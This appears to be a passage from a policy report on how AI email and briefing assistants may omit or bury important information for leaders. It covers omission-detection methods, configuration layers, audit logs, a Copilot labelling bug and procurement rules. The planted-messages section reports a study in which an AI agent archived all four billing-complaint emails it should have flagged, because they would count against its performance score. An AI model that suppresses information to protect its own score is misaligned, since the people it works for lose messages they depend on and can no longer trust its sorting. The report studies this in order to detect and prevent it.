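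This is less of a problem in a hospital, where many clinicians trained to similar standards wrote the summaries, than in a leader's office that may have had three chiefs of staff in a decade. An organization could balance the chiefs' habits by asking people from safety, finance and legal to mark what mattered in a sample of old files, or by giving extra weight to facts that later proved important in an audit or inquiry, though there will be few of these. Even without these corrections, the method could show whether a new assistant omits things the old staff would have included, but including them would not prove that the briefing is complete.

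### Altering one fact in the source

OmitEHR still relies on a language model to decide whether a summary covers a given sentence. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tries to determine this by changing the source and leaving the summary unchanged.

The finance director's memo about closing a plant said that the regulator had not yet granted a permit. COVERAGE-TRACE would make a copy of the memo in which the regulator has granted it. A language model then computes the probability of each token in the finished summary, once given the original memo and once given the altered copy. If the summary mentions the missing permit, it should be less probable given the altered copy, and if it doesn't, the change should make little difference.

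For a summary S of T tokens and a source X, the method takes the average log-probability per token:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(token | X and the earlier tokens of S)

It then subtracts the value for the altered source X′:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

To illustrate with invented numbers, the score of a summary that mentions the permit might fall from −1.20 to −1.50, so Δ is 0.30. The score of one that leaves it out might fall from −1.20 to −1.21, so Δ is 0.01, which suggests an omission. Averaging over several alterations of the same fact makes the result depend less on the wording of any one.

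The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a certain fact and the other omitted it or made it vague. They measured how often the method gave a randomly chosen summary with the omission a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. With several alterations per fact, it did so 76% to 83% of the time across four models, compared with 64% for the best method that looked only at the text. When they altered the wrong fact, the rate fell to about 54%, so the method responds to the particular fact being tested.

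But the method also responds to wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source changes the summary's probability, even though the meaning is the same. After the researchers subtracted the effect of such harmless changes, its success rate fell to between 59% and 62%. This is a serious weakness because assistants constantly reword their sources.

COVERAGE-TRACE also needs someone to choose the fact. An executive who is already worried about the permit can look for it in a five-line summary. The method makes more sense as an automatic check on thousands of summaries, with something like OmitEHR supplying the facts. An organization would need a scoring model whose token probabilities it can read, but this need not be the model that wrote the summary, so it could run a freely available one.

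### Sampling the low-priority pile

A much simpler first check for email is to have a person read a random sample of the messages the assistant ranked low. Suppose the assistant gives low priority to 33,000 of an executive's messages a year, or about 90 a day. A trusted colleague reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds none that matter.

That is encouraging, but even if 1% of the pile were important, a sample of 300 would contain no important messages about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, or some 330 important messages a year. When a sample contains no failures, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit. If the colleague had found one important message, the limit would be about 1.6%, or roughly 520 a year.

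The miss rate depends on how many important messages the assistant surfaced. If it surfaced 1,000, it could have missed as many as 330 of 1,330, or 25%, even though the sample contained no important messages. At a minute per message, reading a sample of 300 takes five hours. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of the omitted messages are important would take a sample of about 3,000 and 50 hours of reading.

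Lucca's study sampled from each category the sorter had assigned, since a purely random sample would have been mostly routine mail. It saved the exact input the sorter had received, so later changes could not affect the test, and removed passwords after one turned up in a trial export. The study also shows why a person has to supply the labels. A count revealed for the first time that the message types stored by the existing system were right 28% of the time. Calling every message an "update" would have been right 57% of the time.

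An organization that oversamples some categories has to correct for that when it estimates the total. It should also include mail the assistant never scored, such as messages an old rule moved to a subfolder. The reasons Outlook stores with messages may help explain a mistake, but only after someone has found it.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare but critical messages. If one message in the pile could have prevented an explosion, the chance that it is among the 300 sampled is less than 1%. The reader also has to recognize that the message is important, and a secretary may not know why a relief valve matters.

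### Planted and paired messages

An organization can test how an assistant handles rare messages by writing some itself. It might send 20 realistic warnings to the executive's inbox over a few months and record which ones the assistant surfaces.

A few test messages can be enough to expose a serious fault. In one example from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an AI agent sorted mail for a fictional product manager who wanted to see anything from customers. Its instructions added that messages about billing complaints would count against its performance score. The test inbox contained four messages about billing complaints that the agent should have forwarded or flagged, and it archived all four.

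A clean result is weaker evidence than a missed warning. If the assistant surfaces all 20 warnings, it could still miss about 14% of messages like them. The test also covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and an invented warning may be clearer than a real one from a nervous employee.

The main difficulty with planting test messages is preventing accidents. Someone who believes a planted report of a failed valve could stop a shipment, so a person who knows about the test has to intercept the report. If the assistant learns from users' behavior, an executive told to ignore the planted warnings would also teach it that safety warnings don't matter. A realistic test mailbox avoids both problems.

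The paired test described earlier, in which the same warning comes from a vice president and an engineer, also works for senders who differ only in name. Only pairs in which the assistant treats the two messages differently are informative. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the assistant treats both messages alike in 85, surfaces only the vice president's in 12, and surfaces only the engineer's in 3. If rank made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so rank probably matters.

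If the assistant ranks the same message differently depending on who sent it, the organization still has to decide whether that is a fault. A vice president may have checked a report before sending it, which is a fair reason to rank it higher, but a preference for familiar surnames is much harder to defend. Paired messages also can't detect a warning that the assistant buries no matter who sends it, because the two results would match.

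### Second assistants and lists of what is missing

Running two assistants on the same material gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose someone checks every message that either assistant surfaced in a month. Assistant A surfaced 40 important messages and B surfaced 36, with 30 in common. B therefore found 30 of A's 40, or 75%. If B also finds 75% of the important messages that A misses, its 36 are 75% of the total, which makes the total 48. Together they surfaced 46, so they both missed about two. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

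The estimate of omissions is too low if both assistants tend to miss the same kinds of messages. Both might favor frequent correspondents, for instance, and leave out messages from the same engineers. The comparison requires a second subscription and time to go through the results, and it gives a second vendor access to confidential mail. Doing this for one month a year will be enough for many organizations.

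The easiest safeguard for briefings is to ask the assistant to list what it left out. If the plant memo's five lines ended with "Not covered: permit status, auditor's objection", the chief executive would know what to ask about. But asking a model the open question "is anything missing?" gives it the kind of task on which Fox and colleagues found models close to guessing.

Fox and colleagues got better results by splitting up the job. One step lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another checks whether the note contains each of them. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told a model to follow the same procedure, with room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, so an empty list of omissions doesn't guarantee that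 a summary is complete. Checking more facts didn't solve the problem, since a crude version that checked about 62 per consultation flagged nearly every complete note. Long lists are also impractical, because a leader who gets 30 omitted points with each summary will soon stop reading them.

Working through long documents in pieces helps models leave out less. When Dou and colleagues had models extract checklist items from a case one part at a time, the extractions included an average of 28 percentage points more of the experts' content than the top models' ordinary summaries did. This method takes more computing time, and someone has to write the checklist.

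Software can also list the documents the assistant never opened, without relying on a model's judgment. Such a list would have revealed the four unused transcripts in the Redbox test. It costs almost nothing to produce, but it can't reveal a fact that the assistant read and then left out.

### A channel that bypasses the assistant

Some information should reach executives and officials without the assistant ranking it first. A company might let its head of safety and its general counsel phone the chief executive directly, and a minister might spend one afternoon a month with the people who run a service. Either arrangement keeps working when the assistant fails in a way nobody thought to test.

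The drawback of a direct line is interruption. If ten people have the chief executive's direct number and each calls twice a week, that is 20 calls a week, and some will be about things that could have waited. Cutting off people who call too often would discourage the cautious callers first. A leader can limit the calls by agreeing in advance on what justifies one, such as an injury or a suspected crime, but the agreement won't cover problems nobody expected.

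The head of safety probably has an assistant too. If it ranks the engineer's note about the valve as low priority, the head of safety has no reason to use the direct line. The engineer therefore also needs a way to reach a person, such as a duty officer who answers the phone.

When someone phones about a matter, staff can check whether the same news had also arrived by email and where the assistant had ranked it. If the assistant ranked 4 of the 12 matters that people phoned about in a year near the bottom, something is wrong with the ranking. That fraction isn't a miss rate for the whole inbox, since people may have phoned because nobody had answered their email.

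## Who configures what is surfaced

People can change what an assistant surfaces at no fewer than seven levels, called configuration layers, from the training of the model to the wording of a single email. An investigator who finds that an assistant buried a warning still has to work out which setting caused this and who could have changed it.

Each cell in the table gives, in order, who controls the layer, whether the principal can see its settings, and whether a change leaves a record. The meeting entries refer to Minute and the briefing entries to Redbox while it ran. The cable entries refer to StateChat because the CIA has disclosed little about its own tools.

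| Layer | Email (mostly direct use) | Meeting notes (both) | British briefings (mostly upstream) | US cables (mostly upstream) | Board papers (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Google; Microsoft or a supplier / no / not public | Model companies / no / not public | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google / model name only / versions in a public form | OpenAI from March 2026, now not public / model name only / memo to staff | Vendor or its supplier / no / not public |
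| Hidden vendor instructions | Microsoft, Google / no / not public | Incubator for AI / yes, in published code / yes | Incubator for AI, DBT / yes, in published code / yes | Not public | Portal vendor / no / not public |
| Product defaults | Microsoft, Google / partly / notices to customers | Incubator for AI / yes, in published code / yes | Incubator for AI, DBT / yes, in published code / yes | Not public | Portal vendor / partly / not public |
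| Administrators | IT department / only by asking / yes, for Copilot settings | Whoever runs the copy / only by asking / not public | Each department / partly, in a public form / not public | State Department / not public / not public | Usually the company secretary / only by asking / not public |
| Staff or delegates | Secretary / filing rules yes, questions to Copilot no / questions stay in the secretary's account | Whoever edits the draft / finished text only / not public | Official / finished paper only / prompts kept 30 days centrally, indefinitely or not public at DBT | Desk officer / finished memo only / not public | Managers who write papers / finished papers only / not public |
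| Principal | Executive / yes / no known history of edits | Anyone who attended, by correcting the draft / yes / not public | Minister, by asking for more / yes / not public | Senior official, by asking for the cables / yes / not public | Director, by asking questions / yes / possibly a chat log |
| Senders | Anyone who writes in / only on opening the message / the message | Speakers / only if present / transcript, until someone deletes it | Authors of source documents / only in the originals / source files | Embassies / only in the cable / the cable | Auditors and advisers / only in the full paper / the paper |

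Outsiders can read the instructions given to the model only for the two British systems, where the government wrote the software and published its code. Published code normally has a dated history of edits, so a programmer could work out what Redbox's instructions were on a given day, assuming the department ran the published version. The British transparency records also list the models. Nobody outside Microsoft can work out Outlook's starting rules this way, because they are undisclosed.

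This openness does little for a minister who reads only the finished paper. An executive with a ranked inbox, by contrast, can write instructions and change filters but cannot see the layers above. A senior official who receives a memo about cables may have no control beyond asking for the cables themselves.

Directors have less protection against suppressed warnings than executives do, because management writes the board's papers and often also controls what the assistant can search. An executive's secretary, IT department and correspondents are usually different people with different interests, so a warning that one of them suppresses has a fair chance of reaching the executive another way.

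The layers also work in sequence, so a secretary's filing rule can stop the executive's own instruction from taking effect, and changing the model, as happened with StateChat, can change the answer to the same prompt.

Senders can influence the assistant through the text of a message or document, sometimes without the executive or official it serves noticing. Microsoft's audit records include a flag for items in which its software detects such an attempt.

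### Administrators' settings and logs in Microsoft 365

An administrator can change what an executive finds without changing anything in the executive's mailbox. In release notes from November, Microsoft (2026) introduced a list of up to 100 "authoritative" sites in SharePoint, its system for shared documents, that rank higher in Copilot Search. This is a sensible way to put the current travel policy above old copies. But if the list includes the finance department's site and not the engineers', an executive who searches for a plant may find its budget before its test results. Administrators can export the list, so an organization could save a copy every month and compare the copies.

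Microsoft can change a default without any action by the administrator. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that Copilot Chat in Outlook would draw on a user's entire inbox, calendar and meetings instead of a single email thread. The change applied to people without the paid Copilot license, starting in January 2026. Someone who asked "What do I need to deal with today?" before and after the change could have got very different answers. New features also roll out gradually within an organization, so two directors of the same company might get different answers in the same week.

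Settings meant to protect secrets also affect what leaders see. In Purview, Microsoft's set of tools for data protection and compliance, a sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that controls how software handles a file or email. According to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026), one label setting now blocks every feature that analyzes content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and the change applies automatically to existing labels. A label that someone put on a safety report years ago, perhaps only to keep it inside the company, could stop an assistant from summarizing it today. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft also plans a control, estimated for January 2027, that would keep some sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers even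 if nobody has labeled them.

Copilot discloses some of these exclusions, though assistants report few omissions without being asked. Data loss prevention policies are rules against exposing sensitive material. When one blocks a document that Copilot needs for an answer, Copilot displays a message that it left out some relevant content because of the organization's policy (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). Administrators can now choose where the link in that message leads, and a page naming someone who can supply the document would be useful. However, if a secretary asked the question, the message appears on the secretary's screen, and the executive may never hear of it.

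According to Microsoft, its audit system records the user, the time, the program, and the name and version of the model when someone uses Copilot. It also records each file, email or other item that Copilot opened, along with the item's sensitivity label and any policy that blocked access, and it logs administrators' changes to Copilot's settings.

Suppose an executive asks Copilot to summarize a month of mail from one plant, and the audit record lists 12 messages. If the mailbox contains 40 messages from the plant, an auditor can identify the 28 that Copilot apparently never opened. But Microsoft's list of audit fields has none for how Copilot ranked the items or which facts it read and then dropped. If one of the 12 messages reported a failed valve test, someone would have to compare that message with the summary to see whether Copilot left the test out.

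The log may not help an auditor review Outlook's "Prioritize my inbox" feature. Microsoft says the log records users' interactions with Copilot, but Outlook scores mail as it arrives, without a user asking. The auditor would probably have to rely on the score and reason that Outlook stores with each message.

The audit record contains identifying numbers for the prompt and the answer but not their text, so finding the wording of a summary takes a further step. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators, makes the same point about audit search results. According to Microsoft, compliance staff can see prompts and responses in a separate part of Purview. For assistants that an organization builds in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that this tool "attempts to retrieve" the text, so an organization should test it before relying on it.

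Meetings are somewhat easier to audit. Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* (2024) announced that the audit record would link to the meeting's recording. An auditor could then compare the summary with what people said, if nobody has deleted the recording.

Organizations pay extra to log other companies' AI programs in the same system, which keeps those records for 180 days. A board that began investigating in December would be too late to see the records for a paper from May.

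### The European Parliament switches features off

In February 2026, the European Parliament turned off AI features built into the work devices of its members (MEPs) and their staff, according to an internal email quoted in Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. The technical support desk explained that some features sent data off the device for tasks the device could do itself. The desk considered it "safer to keep such features disabled" until it knew how much data the service providers received.

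Parliament officials described the shutdown of AI features as temporary, and ordinary email and calendar programs kept working, according to Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*. CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns* lists writing assistants among the tools affected. The Parliament declined to tell Politico exactly which features it had disabled, so it is unclear how many of them had been summarizing members' mail.

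Switching a feature off is the only control that completely removes its omissions, and it needs no audit. It also removes the feature's benefits, and an MEP who can't get a summary of a 200-page file may read none of it. The European Parliament switched the feature off because of where the data went, and the quality of the summaries doesn't seem to have been a factor.

The decision also had limited reach. The support desk could only urge members to take similar care with their private devices. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by July about 2,100 people, roughly 20% of the Parliament's staff, were using AI every day. Committee chairs complained that month about AI-drafted amendments, a few of which cited laws that don't exist. There is no evidence that disabling the built-in features drove people to public chatbots, but it did not keep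 AI out of the papers that members read and write.

The Parliament then built its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, with models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. The Hub runs on the Parliament's systems, which should give the institution more control over settings and logs, though it is unclear what the Hub will record. Whoever picks among the four models can also affect a summary. Mistral is the only European supplier of the four. On November 12, MEPs voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that favors European AI tools in EU institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

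Since 2024, European Parliament staff have had to label work they produce with AI, but MEPs don't have to label their own amendments, questions or speeches. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that the administration is preparing new guidelines, and that making them binding on MEPs may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure. If staff follow the existing rule, an MEP reading their note knows to ask what the software left out, but colleagues reading the MEP's amendment get no such warning.

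Checking can take a long time even when the text is fully visible. The European Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described an MEP who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong.

### Confidential emails that Copilot should not have read

Software can also fail to apply a setting that administrators have configured correctly. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails labeled confidential, even though organizations had set a data loss prevention policy to prevent this. Customers first reported the problem on January 21. Microsoft's February 3 service advisory, quoted in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear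 to be affected.

Microsoft responded that users had seen only information they were already authorized to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts that this was technically true but considers it irrelevant, because the policies barred the software from processing the emails at all. Both points are valid. On Microsoft's account, the fault did not show one employee another's mail, but it could still have led an executive to share confidential text by accident. An executive's Drafts folder can contain a dismissal letter the executive decided not to send, and a sentence from it could have turned up in a summary that the executive pasted into a briefing.

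Microsoft deployed a fix, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. TechInformed found that public copies of the advisory omitted when the defect was introduced, how many organizations it affected and how many emails Copilot had processed. An affected organization could have searched its own audit log for items labeled confidential that Copilot had opened, if the log had recorded them correctly.

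The settings were correct, so a list of them would not have revealed the fault, but a test might have. An administrator could put a harmless message with a confidential label in each folder of a test mailbox, ask Copilot about the messages every week, and record the answers.

This fault made Copilot surface too much, which users could notice. The same kind of error could make it skip a folder it should have read. An executive would then get a shorter summary with nothing odd in it, and might never report the problem. Tests should therefore include both messages that Copilot should find and messages that it shouldn't.

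### American rules for the model itself

A government can try to set terms for how the AI models it buys behave. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be accurate and objective, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

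*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its contracting staff in May. The White House memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

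Every agency must ask a vendor for four things:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to send feedback about biased output

These do not include the hidden instructions. An agency may also ask for those if it thinks its planned use requires it, as well as for the vendor's content filters and bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made to another company's model. An agency that asked for all of this would know more about its assistant than any principal in the table can learn from public sources, while one that asked only for the minimum might learn little beyond what is already on the vendor's website.

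The exception for users' own requests leaves a gap when staff use an assistant to prepare what an official reads. Suppose a desk officer tells StateChat to summarize a month of cables in a way that supports the administration's policy. The developer has complied with the principle because the user asked for the slant, but the assistant secretary who reads the memo doesn't see that request.

Neither the principle of acknowledging uncertainty nor the principle of neutrality fully covers omission. The first would help when a summary gives conclusions without their evidence, and a model that consistently dropped facts unwelcome to one party might well violate the second. But a model that leaves out a tenth of the important facts in every long document, regardless of which party they favor, could satisfy both.

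The case for the order is that taxpayers should not fund software with a hidden political lean, and that a customer may specify what it buys. Officials are also unlikely to detect such a lean. But neutrality has no agreed measure, and the memo sets no test or passing score. Agencies under the president decide what counts as a violation, and they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct one. A vendor that wants to keep its contracts therefore has reason to train its models not to give answers the administration would dislike, including accurate ones. If several vendors did this, comparing their models would not reveal the missing answers.

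The requirements don't apply to national security systems, although the memo encourages agencies to follow them there where feasible. They therefore probably apply to StateChat, which handles nothing classified, but not to most of the software that CIA analysts would use for secret reporting.

### What a usable record of configuration would contain

The record should let someone reconstruct, months later, why a particular item did or did not reach the principal. It would need:

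- the name and version of the model, with the date of each change
- the instructions around the model, or the words "not disclosed" where the vendor keeps them secret
- the defaults that applied to this user on each date, with the vendor's notices
- administrators' settings, including favored sites, labels and blocking policies, and who changed each one and why
- staff's filing rules and templates, and the prompts behind each briefing
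- the principal's own instructions, including earlier versions
- for each summary or ranking, the items that the assistant could reach, the ones it opened, and any scores and cutoffs
- the results of tests with planted messages, including the dates

Suppose the engineer's warning about the relief valve arrives on March 12 and an investigator asks about it in September. The investigator might find from the record that the assistant had access to the message but scored it "normal" and left it out of a briefing that included only high-scoring messages. The company would then change the instructions. If the investigator instead found that a rule written by a former secretary had moved the message before the assistant saw it, the company would delete the rule.

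Most of these entries change only a few times a year, so keeping them takes little effort. The lists of items are much larger, but software can produce them automatically, and Microsoft's audit log already covers the items that Copilot opened. An organization could keep the lists for as long as it keeps the papers they helped to produce.

The record would also be sensitive, because it shows what a leader asks about and what they ignore. Internal audit is better placed to keep it than the leader's own office, whose staff control several of the configuration layers. Auditors could keep the record closed by default and open only the entries for a particular decision when someone has a reason to review them.

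An organization will often be unable to record the vendor's hidden instructions because it can't see them. It can partly make up for this by running the same test messages every week and filing the results by date. If the assistant surfaces 18 of 20 warnings one week and 11 the next, and nobody inside the organization has changed a setting, the administrator can ask the vendor what caused the drop.

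## Whether control over attention is passing to assistants and vendors

A vendor that can change what thousands of leaders see, often without their noticing, seems to have some power over them. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. What leaders see affects what they decide.
2. Leaders seldom open the originals behind a summary or a ranking.
3. A few vendors supply most of the assistants.
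4. People who depend on an assistant can't see how it filters or contest the result.

If all four are true, assistants influence decisions, and some agenda-setting power has moved out of the leader's office. Vendors would control leaders' attention only if they also directed that influence, so a leader can lose control of what they see without anyone else gaining it.

### Experiments with summaries and decisions

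In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 American adults about four products they might buy for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. After reading the seller's description, some people read an AI summary of customer reviews and then four of the reviews, while others read the reviews before the summary. The researchers had edited Amazon's summaries to create a favorable and an unfavorable version for each product, both covering the same features.

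On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's attitudes an average of 0.64 points in its own direction. It moved them by an estimated 0.89 points or so if they read it before the reviews, and by 0.39 if they read it afterward. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. People also underestimated the summary's effect. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved them more than the reviews in about 28%.

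People who read the reviews after a summary could still change their minds, which supports the objection that originals remain available. An executive who reads a memo after its summary should be able to do the same. The summaries in the experiment were also more one-sided than most real ones, so they probably had more effect.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search results about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries moved attitudes toward the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a summary would be at about the 60th percentile of those who saw none.

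The summaries affected support for public policies, the outcome closest to a minister's decision, less consistently. Summaries about harms shifted it by 0.23 standard deviations, but summaries about benefits had no clear effect on it. Putting the summary at the top of the page increased its influence on attitudes but not on policy support. Summaries about benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the issue. A minister with papers on twelve subjects in one evening's box will know little about some of them.

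A third experiment found a much larger effect. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of people who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. But only 70 people took part, and the researchers had chosen summaries that drastically changed the review's tone, for example from negative to positive. Ordinary summaries, which distort less, would have less effect.

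None of these experiments tested executives or officials making decisions at work. Leaders have advisers and often know the subject, which should make a summary less influential, but they also have less time for each item. There is good evidence that summaries affect the decisions of people in general, but the size of the effect on a board or a minister is unknown.

### How often readers open the source

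The best evidence on whether people check sources comes from records of their browsing. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the web use in March 2025 of 900 American adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center monitor it. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, Google's summary at the top of the results. On pages with an Overview, people clicked on a source cited in it in only about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without one, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

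The difference remained after the researchers allowed for search wording and each person's habits, though this kind of study can't prove that the Overviews caused it. Many searches are also for small facts that one line can answer. An executive reading about a plant closure has more reason to check than someone looking up a film's running time.

Even people told to judge the accuracy of AI answers may check few of the references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on no more than about 12% of any system's references, yet they were mostly satisfied with the answers. The evidence is only suggestive because the study was so small.

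Other results are less discouraging. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI system for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people clicked on an average of 3.83 results when they had a summary and 4.67 when they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 30 people could easily miss a real drop of that size.

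The split in *The Decision to Verify* suggests that an average checking rate is a poor guide to any one office. One private secretary may open every source while another opens none. A minister could therefore lose a safeguard when a secretary changes jobs, even if the software and the look of the briefings stay the same.

Surveys mostly measure what people say about checking AI output. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said they double-checked AI answers to a moderate degree. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 American workers rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 84% of executives surveyed by Workiva, which sells reporting software, were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no person had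 reviewed. Some of those executives may still check important papers despite their confidence.

Better design can make summaries easier to check. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart failure patients that link key details to the original records. In a pilot, physicians who used them often reviewed charts faster, with no loss of accuracy. A briefing tool could similarly link each claim to its source page, though the links would not reveal facts the summary left out.

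### How concentrated the supply is

Microsoft had sold more than 30 million paid licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot by July 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Copilot supera i 30 milioni di licenze a pagamento*. That is about one license for every fifteen of the roughly 450 million paid business seats Microsoft had for its office software at the start of the year. Microsoft's study *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that millions of people in more than a million companies use Copilot every week. It also found that people used Copilot's chat mostly for writing, so the number of licenses overstates how many people use it for reading.

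Google could reach even more people, since Gmail has about three billion users. But most of them have personal accounts, and few of those users had access to AI Inbox in May.

The underlying models also come from a small group of companies. Redbox, Parlex, StateChat and the European Parliament's EPGenAI Hub all used models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. But customers can switch models, as the State Department did when it replaced Anthropic's model in StateChat within days.

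Replacing the company that runs the mailbox is much harder, because it also stores the calendar, the files and the record of who may see what. Satya Nadella told investors in July 2026 that for a company, "models are an input". He presented Microsoft's products as the best layer for using any model (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). If he is right, competition among model makers may lower prices and improve summaries without weakening Microsoft's position. Microsoft can also afford to wait for an AI product to pay off. Its cloud business brought in $63.9 billion in the quarter that ended in September (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*).

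American agencies got several assistants at very low introductory prices. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced one-year offers of $1 from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google charged $0.47 per agency and xAI, the maker of Grok, $0.42. Microsoft offered up to a year of Copilot free to agencies with its most expensive government license. These deals let agencies try competing products, but staff can build their routines around a tool before the agency has to decide whether it's worth the full price.

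Under federal purchasing guidance from April 2025, agencies are to avoid depending on one vendor, for example by requiring contract terms on transparent pricing and on moving data to another supplier. For an assistant, the data terms should also cover the instructions an official has written and the preferences the software has stored. Without that information, a new assistant would start with no record of what the official considers important.

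Products also disappear quickly, as Prioritize my inbox did, which limits how long any one of them can influence what a leader reads. But an executive who loses an Outlook feature usually still has Outlook, and Microsoft will probably supply the replacement.

### Who can see and contest the filter

Leaders can't see most of the configuration layers, but many can write some of the rules, ask for the original documents, or stop using the assistant. A chief executive who dislikes the rankings can have them turned off within hours. A minister who doesn't know that staff used an assistant has less control, but can require staff to disclose its use.

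The engineer who wrote to the chief executive about the relief valve can do none of this. They can't see the message's score or find out that a summary dropped its third paragraph. The premise about contesting the filter therefore applies more to the people who write to leaders than to leaders themselves.

Wang and colleagues suggest that shopping sites let reviewers and sellers flag summaries that omit relevant context. A company could similarly send an assistant's summary of a report to both the chief executive and the report's author, who knows what the report contains and has a reason to object if the main point is missing. Some authors would also complain just because the summary was short, so someone would have to decide which complaints deserve a correction. This would not suit secret assessments, because the summary could show a junior author what the leader was considering.

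Human staff have motives of their own, and their choices about what to pass on have always been hard to contest. Executives at Star, for example, withheld information from their board. An assistant may also summarize nearly as well as a person. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI's summaries got an average rating of 7.00 out of 10, against 7.39 for the clinicians'. The clinicians' summaries contained more relevant information, but the AI's had fewer important omissions.

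Staff also filter what leaders read, so an objection to assistants has to show that they filter worse than staff do, or in a way that is harder to correct. Scale is the best reason to think their filtering is harder to correct. Haldeman controlled the papers of one president, while a change to Copilot can affect offices all over the world in the same week.

### Formal and real authority

An assistant can also take power away from staff and return it to the leader. "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations", a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. A minister has the formal authority to approve a safety rule for bicycle batteries, but if the minister knows too little to judge the options, he or she will usually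 accept the officials' recommendation, which gives the officials the real authority.

In the basic model, the principal investigates the options and learns what they are worth with probability E. An agent, in this case the staff, investigates separately and succeeds with probability e. An informed principal picks the best option, which is worth B. If only the staff are informed, the principal accepts their recommendation. With probability α, it is also the principal's best option, and otherwise it is worth nothing to the principal. If nobody is informed, nothing happens, because choosing blindly is too risky. Before the cost of investigating, the principal's expected benefit is:

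E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose B is 100, the minister has a 20% chance of becoming informed alone, the staff have an 80% chance, and α is 0.7. The expected benefit is 20 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 100, or 64.8, and the staff's recommendation determines 64% of decisions. If an assistant that can search the raw material raises the minister's chance to 50%, the expected benefit rises to 78 and the staff's recommendation determines only 40% of decisions. The strongest argument for assistants is that they make the minister less dependent on what a private office chooses to pass on.

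But Aghion and Tirole also showed that agents have less reason to investigate when the principal is more likely to overrule them. If the staff's chance of becoming informed fell to 40%, the expected benefit would be 50 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 100, or 64, slightly less than before the minister had the assistant. A leader who adopts an assistant therefore has reason to keep rewarding staff for finding things out.

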